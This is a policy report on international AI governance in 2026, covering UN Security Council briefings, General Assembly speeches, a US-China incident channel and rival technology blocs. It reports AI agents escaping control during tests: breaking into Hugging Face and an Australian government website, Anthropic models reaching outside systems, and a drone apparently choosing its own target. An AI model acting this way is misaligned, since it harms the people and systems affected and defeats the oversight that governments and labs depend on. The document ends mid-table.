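The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page for that session, Baerbock's successor as Assembly president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the new co-chairs on 16 October 2026. Saint Kitts and Nevis wants computing power and a voice in how others develop AI, and South Korea makes many of the world's memory chips.

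The move to New York will make the Dialogue easier for diplomats to attend, because almost every state has a mission there and some small states have none in Geneva. Attending may be harder for everyone else, since activists and researchers will need visas from the United States, which rejected the Dialogue in 2025 but sent a speaker to Geneva. The UN's own digital office will take over coordination from the ITU and UNESCO. Guterres, who pushed for the Dialogue for years, leaves office at the end of 2026. Chatham House notes that his successor could not abolish it, since the Assembly created it, but could give it less attention.

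Participants in Geneva said what they wanted from the next session. Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, wanted a flexible reference framework that governments could adapt into national law, and more trained regulators in the global South. The co-chairs of the safety cluster suggested matching the Scientific Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's clusters, so that evidence would reach the delegates who need it. For example, the security and alignment group's findings on loss of control would go straight to the delegates discussing safety. Williams and Cha could arrange this without a new mandate from the Assembly.

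## The Security Council and the General Debate of September 2026

Every UN member state could take part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but there was no voting. Only 15 states vote in the Security Council, though its decisions can bind all 193 UN members. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the heads of three AI companies were among the speakers. The same week, leaders and ministers gave their yearly speeches in the General Assembly, and 128 delegations raised AI.

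### Five meetings and the states that called them

Five states have used their month as Council president to call a formal meeting on AI or new technology in general. Any UN member can ask to speak in an open debate, while normally only the Council's members and the people they invite speak in a briefing.

| Meeting | Called by | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security | Briefing |
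| December 2024 | United States | AI and the maintenance of peace and security | Briefing |
| September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international peace and security | Open debate |
| September 2026 | France | Risks of frontier AI, including loss of control | Briefing |
| November 2026 | Latvia | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change | Open debate |

So far, permanent members have called the briefings and elected members have called the open debates. Five meetings are too few to prove a rule, but elected members are chosen by the votes of other states, so they have some reason to let those states speak.

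Britain probably held the Security Council's first meeting on AI risks in 2023 because of its own AI summit, which it had announced the month before. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, the Chinese delegate compared unrestrained AI to a "runaway horse", while the American delegate was more worried about censorship and repression. China's ambassador also accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back other countries' technology, the South China Morning Post reported. Less than four months later, Britain left China out of the Bletchley session on safety testing.

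The United States called the second meeting a month before the Biden administration left office, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. The administration had promoted a General Assembly resolution on AI earlier that year and probably wanted to present its record. China's new ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated his country's complaint that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024).

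South Korea wanted a wider discussion at its 2025 debate, which President Lee Jae Myung chaired. The United Nations page for the debate lists generative AI, systems that support military decisions, and AI-enabled weapons as reasons for holding it. Yoshua Bengio, then leading the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that some AI systems could surpass most humans across most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. This nearly matches the usual definition of AGI, though he did not use the term. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that such systems might end up irreversibly outside anyone's control, and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small.

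Loss of control had come up in the Council a year before France's meeting, but as one danger among many. Developing countries repeatedly raised a different fear, being left behind, according to *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The United States had reversed its position since Blinken's meeting nine months earlier. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports.

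On the last day of 2025, at the end of its two-year Council term, Slovenia issued a statement with France, Denmark and Greece. The four promised to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on AI governance. The Stimson Center attributes their caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should play any role in it.

### The four briefers of 23 September 2026

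France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026, when many foreign ministers were in New York anyway. A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI systems slipping out of control, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*.

Recent events made it easier to draw attention to the subject. The UN's Scientific Panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outside systems during similar tests. Two of the three companies in the meeting had therefore lost track of their agents, and such agents had broken into the third, Hugging Face.

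Bengio, now co-chair of the Scientific Panel, spoke first. He said the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He responded to the common suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt by saying that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He wanted governments to license frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his other requests: a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

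Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked states for common standards to measure what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other about new weaknesses.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who spoke by video, expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses" in data centres within a year or two, perhaps less. He proposed three kinds of agreement. The first would be narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. The third would set common tests for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter for global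 security.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, also on video, thought the biggest danger was instead unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Reuters reports in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, published by The Indian Express, that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than American ones.

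All four briefers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. The heads of the companies were therefore asking governments for something that governments had declined to include in the Global Dialogue's purpose a year earlier.

The proposals also suited the people who made them. OpenAI and Anthropic already run large safety tests, so a common standard might burden smaller rivals more. Delangue called for more open-source AI, and his company runs the main platform for it. Amodei's verification system is the proposal most likely to burden his own company, because foreign governments could use it to check Anthropic's claims about its models.

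Bengio and the executives disagreed about whether the companies could slow down on their own. The companies often say they are trapped in a race. Bengio told the Council, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman said that OpenAI had previously slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would go as slowly as necessary, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

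Those statements partly support Bengio, since a company that has slowed once can do it again. But Amodei also said that the risks are larger than any one company. If Anthropic alone stopped for a year, the danger would still come from its rivals. That argument leads to a rule for everyone, which governments would have to make.

### What the permanent members answered

France and Britain agreed that there should be common rules. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He compared AI with the early atomic age and with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.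 Delangue warned against science-fiction imagery at the same meeting.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the warnings and wanted rigorous testing, more government insight into what companies are doing, and better defences for when something goes wrong. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that governments cannot "outsource to private companies the first duty of government". Britain also wants a single set of global principles and standards, but it plans to work on them through its G20 presidency rather than the Council.

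Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that the technology's rapid advance was no reason to pause it or constrain it with new global structures. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. He thought the Council should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise.

This principle would rule out governing frontier AI for a long time, since the people who build it admit they do not fully understand it. Washington does not apply the principle at home. It put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, so the American objection is mainly to other countries having a say.

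Kratsios also used the new official American vocabulary. He described the United States as the world leader in frontier "Super Intelligence", according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The meeting was about whether machines might escape human control, so a delegate could reasonably have wondered whether he meant ordinary chatbots or systems more intelligent than all of humanity.

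Fu Cong asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also said that countries should be free to choose the AI technology they use, which in practice is a defence of Chinese exports. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted people to keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on the controls. He added that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. Russia and the United States therefore both preferred national rules, though the United States was much more willing to leave AI to companies.

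### The Congolese objection

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people and no leading AI company, holds an elected seat on the Council for 2026 and 2027. Its foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the meeting that developing countries should not be only users of technology that others design, or "the mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in writing. She did not want AI to repeat the economic imbalances of earlier decades, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

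Her objection applies to most of the texts on frontier AI so far, which few African states have signed. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of its technology. That might address part of her complaint if the exports are cheap enough, but buyers still have no influence over the standards.

A good safety standard can protect people who did not write it. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Kinshasa, the Congolese would be better off with a foreign standard than with none. But the people who write a standard also decide what it covers. One drafted by Britain, France and two American companies would probably cover biological weapons at length, with little on whether a model works in Lingala or who trains on Congolese data.

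### The small states on the Council

In 2026 five of the ten elected members have fewer than 10 million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Latvia, Liberia and Panama. The main news reports on the meeting quote the executives and the permanent members at length and hardly mention these five. Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'* gives one sentence to Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, who warned that "today's hesitation" could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". The article puts his words among remarks about AI weapons, so he may have meant those weapons rather than loss of control.

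Small states had more influence through the Council's procedures than through speeches. Slovenia, with about two million people, started the four-country statement of December 2025. Latvia, which is slightly smaller, took over the presidency for the first time in November 2026 and chose new technology as its main subject.

Latvia also set up an informal group of experts on emerging threats with Greece, which avoided a fight over a formal body. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that the permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a new subsidiary body or agenda item. An informal group can meet without that consensus, but its findings do not bind the Council.

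Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said that the Council did not intend to create a global framework for regulating AI and that this job belonged to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Safak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Her position makes sense for a small state, since Latvia will lose its Council seat at the end of 2027 but will keep its vote in the Assembly.

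### Is loss of control a matter for the Council?

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace, a term the Charter does not define. The Council has read the term broadly, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. A threat therefore does not require an army or hostile intent, and an AI system that nobody controls could qualify.

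According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes it easier to get knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which are already the Council's business. The European diplomat who spoke to Reuters went further, saying that the key issue was whether algorithms that interact with each other could one day "trigger a war", and that such problems fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". Amodei agreed that the risks were serious enough for the Council and should not be left to ministries of economy or technology.

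The summer's break-ins make the diplomat's scenario more plausible than it sounds. During a crisis, a government might blame a neighbour for something a stray AI agent did, and this could lead to war even if no AI system intended one.

The Center's writing, mostly about AI in armed conflict, explains why the Council would struggle with a case like this. The Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that members can attribute to someone. Nobody has yet worked out how AI should affect a finding under Article 39. The Ebola precedent does not help much with the remedy either. In 2014 the Council mainly asked states to send help and keep their borders open, whereas a response to a runaway AI system might mean ordering a government to shut down a company's data centre.

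The United States and China could both veto such an order. Altman and Amodei asked the Council for help a day after their own government said it would accept no international scheme. Neither appears to have asked the Council to use its binding powers.

The Council could still reach some agreements despite the veto. In 2004 the permanent members all feared that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction, and the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws to prevent it. Amodei's ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is similar enough that a follow-up resolution is imaginable. Agreement on loss of control would be harder, because the obligation would fall on the leading companies and their governments instead of on terrorists.

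Resolution 1540 also shows what Wagner's objection would mean inside the Council. Fifteen states made a law for the whole world, and some of the others complained that the Council should not legislate for them. Seven elected members can block a resolution that all five permanent members want, because it needs nine votes to pass. But Africa's 54 states share three of the ten elected seats, and the elected members cannot pass anything over a single veto.

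Putting AI before the Council also changes what governments can ask for. Foreign ministers can raise attacks, weapons and loss of control there, and the Council can respond with tools such as sanctions, but it has no computing power or training budget to distribute. If frontier AI became mainly a Council subject, states that want access would have to make their case to a body that cannot grant it. This has not happened so far because the Global Dialogue, which runs alongside the Council's discussions, covers capacity-building.

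Another problem was who could speak, and when. Four people from outside government, three of whom run companies with a direct interest in the outcome, briefed the Council before its members spoke. Most UN members could not speak at the meeting. Altman addressed the Council while Australia's prime minister, whose country is not on the Council, was telling reporters in New York what OpenAI's agent had done to his government's website.

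The Council normally hears outside experts first, and a co-founder of Anthropic briefed its first AI meeting in 2023. The executives also know things that governments need to know. But France could easily have found a wider range of people. All four briefers came from North America or France. No one from a Chinese company spoke, nor did Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Bengio.

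### The General Debate

In the General Debate, each member state speaks on subjects it chooses, without having to respond to other speakers. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of 194 statements raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022, when the debate took place two months before ChatGPT came out. Natorski found about 39 such speeches in 2023, though that figure comes from a separate count.

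The figure shows how widely the subject has spread but not how much speakers cared about it, since a speech with one sentence on AI counts as much as one mostly about AI. In his closing remarks, Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said many delegations had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable when it does harm. This was a rough summary of other people's speeches, so it is little evidence of Bangladesh's own policy.

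According to a UN summary of the debate, questions of "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent. For Bengio, control means that engineers can stop a machine, while a government with no AI industry is often concerned that foreigners own it. A count of speeches about control would combine these two concerns.

John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, expressed the second concern. His country has roughly 400,000 people and has never sat on the Security Council. He thought AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services if governed well, but warned that poor governance could deepen inequality, put people out of work, expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere". Wagner had used the same phrase in the Council. Among the other small states, Singapore proposed its framework convention on AI safeguards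 in this debate, and Saint Kitts and Nevis asked for computing power, skills and investment.

Estimates of what these countries could gain from AI vary widely. According to the same Reuters report, the World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they moved quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund expected AI to add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, in the right circumstances. If the IMF's estimate is closer, governments that put access ahead of safety are doing so for a fairly modest gain.

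Secretary-General Guterres and President Trump, the two most prominent speakers on AI, spoke less than an hour apart on 22 September. Days earlier, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality. In the Assembly, he said that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. He later called the climate crisis and AI "chapters of the same story", about who has power and who does not, and wanted developing countries to have an equal voice on both.

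Trump also compared AI with climate change, but drew the opposite conclusion. He said the people who had predicted disaster from global warming were now predicting that AI would kill everyone. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, announced that its official name was now "Super Intelligence", and promised that the Department of Justice would watch it closely.

His comparison is a poor guide to AI risk, even for someone who shares his view of climate science, because different people are giving the warnings. Altman and Amodei, who told the Council the next day that AI might endanger humanity, run two of the American companies whose growth Trump had just promised not to stifle. One can doubt their motives, but they are not climate campaigners.

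President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine warned of a more immediate loss of control. He said there was a real possibility that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that his country needed peace before then. A University of Michigan professor told the Associated Press that a Russian drone had apparently chosen its own target the month before and killed three Ukrainians (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*).

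### What came of the two meetings

The Council's meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development. The General Debate could not decide anything either, since delegations only give speeches there. Trump received Xi Jinping the day after the Council met, and their governments were already discussing a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents. All four briefers had put this idea to the Council, but the United States and China were closer to adopting it than the Council as a whole was.

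Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". That seems about right for the Council. The meeting produced a public record. The American and Chinese governments heard the heads of leading companies say that their products might endanger everyone, and both had to state a position in reply. If there is a worse incident, a government will be able to bring the subject back to the Council without having to explain why it belongs there.

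Latvia brought the subject back to the Council within two months, in a broader form. The expert group first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and the open debate began six days later. On the debate's second day, Saudi Arabia, which is not a Council member, asked for clear disclosure of what AI systems can do, where they fail and what risks they carry (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*).

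At Latvia's debate, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods for evaluating and verifying its risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted AI companies held to account like the makers of aircraft and medicines. He told the members to use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel for this, and did not ask the Council to make the rules itself.

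He had been more specific in South Korea's debate in September 2025, when he asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In the week before Latvia's debate, around 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on such a treaty. By then, diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than 12 years.

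## Arrangements led by the United States and China

The United States and China can make agreements with each other without the Security Council. In September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Each government has also been recruiting partner countries for its own project.

### The incident channel

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not turn them into regular meetings. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept US export controls on chips out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet accepted the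 proposal.

It accepted within the week. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Bessent's phrase about national security is the best guide. By that standard, an American agent that got into a Chinese power company would probably qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably would not, because both companies are American. The intrusion into Australia's health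 statistics database would also fall outside the channel, because Australia is not part of it.

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. According to the US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026), which cites Reuters, the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Setting up a communication line between Washington and Beijing is easier than ensuring that the two governments have information to share over it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, argues that companies in neither country give their government enough. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. A White House agreement commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator.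 The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

China's government has far more power over its companies than the US government does, but it divides AI supervision among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

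Some domestic rules require AI developers to report incidents. California requires them to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model, and New York allows about 72 hours for reporting, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* from GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. China's rules also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. But California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, and a developer normally has 15 days to file one, so a Treasury official who relied on them might contact Beijing two weeks late.

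In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They base it partly on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. In their view, such talks last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

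The maritime talks are also a warning that the AI channel could fail in a crisis, when both governments would need it most. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Six months later, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What Shenzhen produced

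Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Exchanging tests is difficult because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains some of the knowledge needed to build one. Before the Beijing summit in May, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) advised the two sides not to share such specialist knowledge, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models.

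Few results of Xi's meeting with Trump were published. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Sinocism's newsletter *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) found little new in the Chinese account except a promise to write an action plan for US-China relations in general. By 20 November, the United States had not published its own account.

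That day Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for the technology. He didn't say what they were or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told the summit he opposed any regulation that might hold the technology back.

Bessent was more specific but not quite consistent. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either version would go beyond Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the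 evidence for the new agreement is Bessent's account, and Xi's published remark was much more general.

Neither government appears to have announced that the channel has opened or that officials held the Dialogue's November session. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump's summary was "Whoever wins SI wins". An incident channel is compatible with the US aim of keeping its advantage, but a limit on training probably is not.

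### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By the end of June 2026, 23 countries and the EU had signed its non-binding founding declaration. That same month, 35 countries signed a separate statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

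Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, described the purpose in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default", and complained that its opponents use other countries' dependency "as a leash". A small state might reasonably worry that Washington could do the same.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

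The signatories declared that economic security is fundamental to national security and set out what they consider sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. They also agreed to set up working groups, for which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a reprint of the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed subjects: pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. VOA reports that the signatories will also cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The group on security and resilience could take up loss of control, but the declaration mainly concerns protecting the technology from rivals.

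Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to the Turkish channel A News. They may not have, since Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still counted ten signatories on 3 December, though this minor site could have missed a late signature. The article also raises questions about who will pay for and oversee a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

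Of the ten signatories, only Singapore and Qatar clearly have fewer than 10 million people. The United States does not seem to have published criteria for admission, but Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the initiative's stated aim is to unite countries that host advanced technology companies. Singapore fits that description well. Its government estimates that the country makes about a tenth of the world's chips, and it has one of the world's busiest ports.

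Qatar has few technology companies of its own but plenty of gas and a very large state investment fund. It also normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. Its government was trying to catch up with its Gulf neighbours on AI, so both sides had something to gain.

Most small states have nothing comparable to offer. Most of those that signed the founding declaration have a particular asset, such as Panama's canal or Norway's energy. But usefulness does not explain every choice. Jeffrey Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* the criticism that the initiative leaves out Canada and Mexico. No African state had signed by June either, not even Rwanda, which exports tantalum for electronics and wrote the AI Playbook for Small States with Singapore.

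Membership has not removed the risks of depending on American technology. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them in June. Five days after the San Francisco Declaration, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant it literally, Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates would lose one of the main benefits they could expect from the partnership.

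### China's objection and its own organisation

Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after the signing, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry said that the technology should benefit all humanity. She opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China has 28 new partners, mostly from the global South, so the count of 29 may include China.

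Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy specialists who were unimpressed. Few of the signatories had sent senior officials, no Western countries had signed, and only a few African ones had. Some participants thought that the event was for show and lacked clear commitments, and that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The discussion's rules kept speakers anonymous. A Western forum hosted it, and a similar discussion in Jakarta or Brasília might have been more favourable.

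It is too early to say who controls the organisation. China proposed it, gathered the signatures and plans to put the headquarters in Shanghai, so it will presumably have the most influence at the start. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade earlier, may be a guide. China holds about a quarter of the votes there, enough to block the most important decisions, yet Britain, Germany and more than 100 other members joined. The AI organisation has so far attracted much less interest.

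Mao's criticism has some merit, since Pax Silica is selective and China's organisation is supposed to be open to everyone. But China also took part in the most exclusive grouping, the incident channel, which has only one other member. Some of the specialists also worried that Pax Silica and China's organisation together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

### Britain's turn at the G20

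Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027. Its foreign secretary told the Security Council that Britain would work on global AI principles at the G20, but the government appears to have published little detail about them.

One advantage of the G20 over both blocs is that the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country can block a text, and the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Britain could probably still get agreement on something narrower, such as common terms for reporting incidents.

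No small state is a member of the G20. Its smallest member country by population is Australia, with about 28 million people, though the African Union has a seat for the continent. Other countries depend on invitations from the host. Singapore often receives one, partly because it convenes an informal group of about 30 small and medium-sized states that passes its views to the G20. As host, Britain could let small states help draft the AI principles if it invites them before the drafting is finished.

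### Renaming AI

Many American texts from this period use the name "Super Intelligence" for the technology. Trump made the name official by executive order on 29 September 2026, a few hours after lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws.

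The order uses the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence for "Super Intelligence", which covers roughly any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This includes spam filters, which lack the abilities of "today's frontier systems" that the order cites to justify the new name.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition that reflects those abilities. The deadline passed on 28 November, and no proposal appears to be public. Only Congress can change the definition in the law itself. Under a narrower definition, agencies would need a new name for ordinary software that was no longer "Super Intelligence" and that they were not supposed to call AI.

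Other governments are signing texts that use the new vocabulary. The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which Kratsios promoted at a conference in Japan in early October, supports wider access for researchers to "Super Intelligence" tools, data and computing power. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the endorsers as the United States, Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The San Francisco Declaration also uses the phrase.

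The White House also says that Xi agreed to the name. Chinese state media still write "artificial intelligence", including in their reports of what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen. In VOA's report, the Chinese spokeswoman uses "SI" when criticising exclusive groupings, but that is probably the broadcaster's wording.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the term is likely to be confused with what researchers mean by superintelligence. It also mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and a Texas congressman that would ban developing superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally building nuclear weapons. If the bill used the executive order's definition, it would also ban spam filters.

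The ambiguity of "superintelligence" creates a more practical problem for diplomats. A news report that the United States and China will hold talks on "superintelligence" suggests they are negotiating over machines that might overpower humanity, when the talks cover AI of every kind. Conversely, if a small state asks for international limits on superintelligence, an American official can take this as a demand to limit the whole industry and reject it on those grounds without discussing the danger the small state had in mind.

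### Who a small deal protects

The main argument for small groups is that only the builders of the most capable systems can restrain them. Small groups also act quickly. Bessent proposed the incident channel on a Sunday, and the White House announced it the following Friday.

Verification is harder to judge. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection during the Cold War. Two governments may well let each other's inspectors into places they would never open to all 193 UN member states. But the United States and China have not agreed on any limit for inspectors to check, and MacCarthy proposes only that they share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities.

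Most specialists expect only limited cooperation between the United States and China for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends lasting ties between the two governments' technical experts and warns against treating their talks as arms control. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel". This approach suits two governments that don't trust each other, because each can make its own companies safer without first checking the other's.

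Some agreements between the United States and China could benefit every country. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals. They suggest that the two governments agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and on cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. Preventing the development of a bioweapon would benefit a country with no AI industry, even if it took no part in the talks. For this reason, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, a commentary from Asialink in Australia, calls for more talks between the two powers.

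The table shows that few small states take part in the arrangements that include the United States. The count excludes Israel because its population is about 10 million.

| Arrangement | Countries | Clearly under 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
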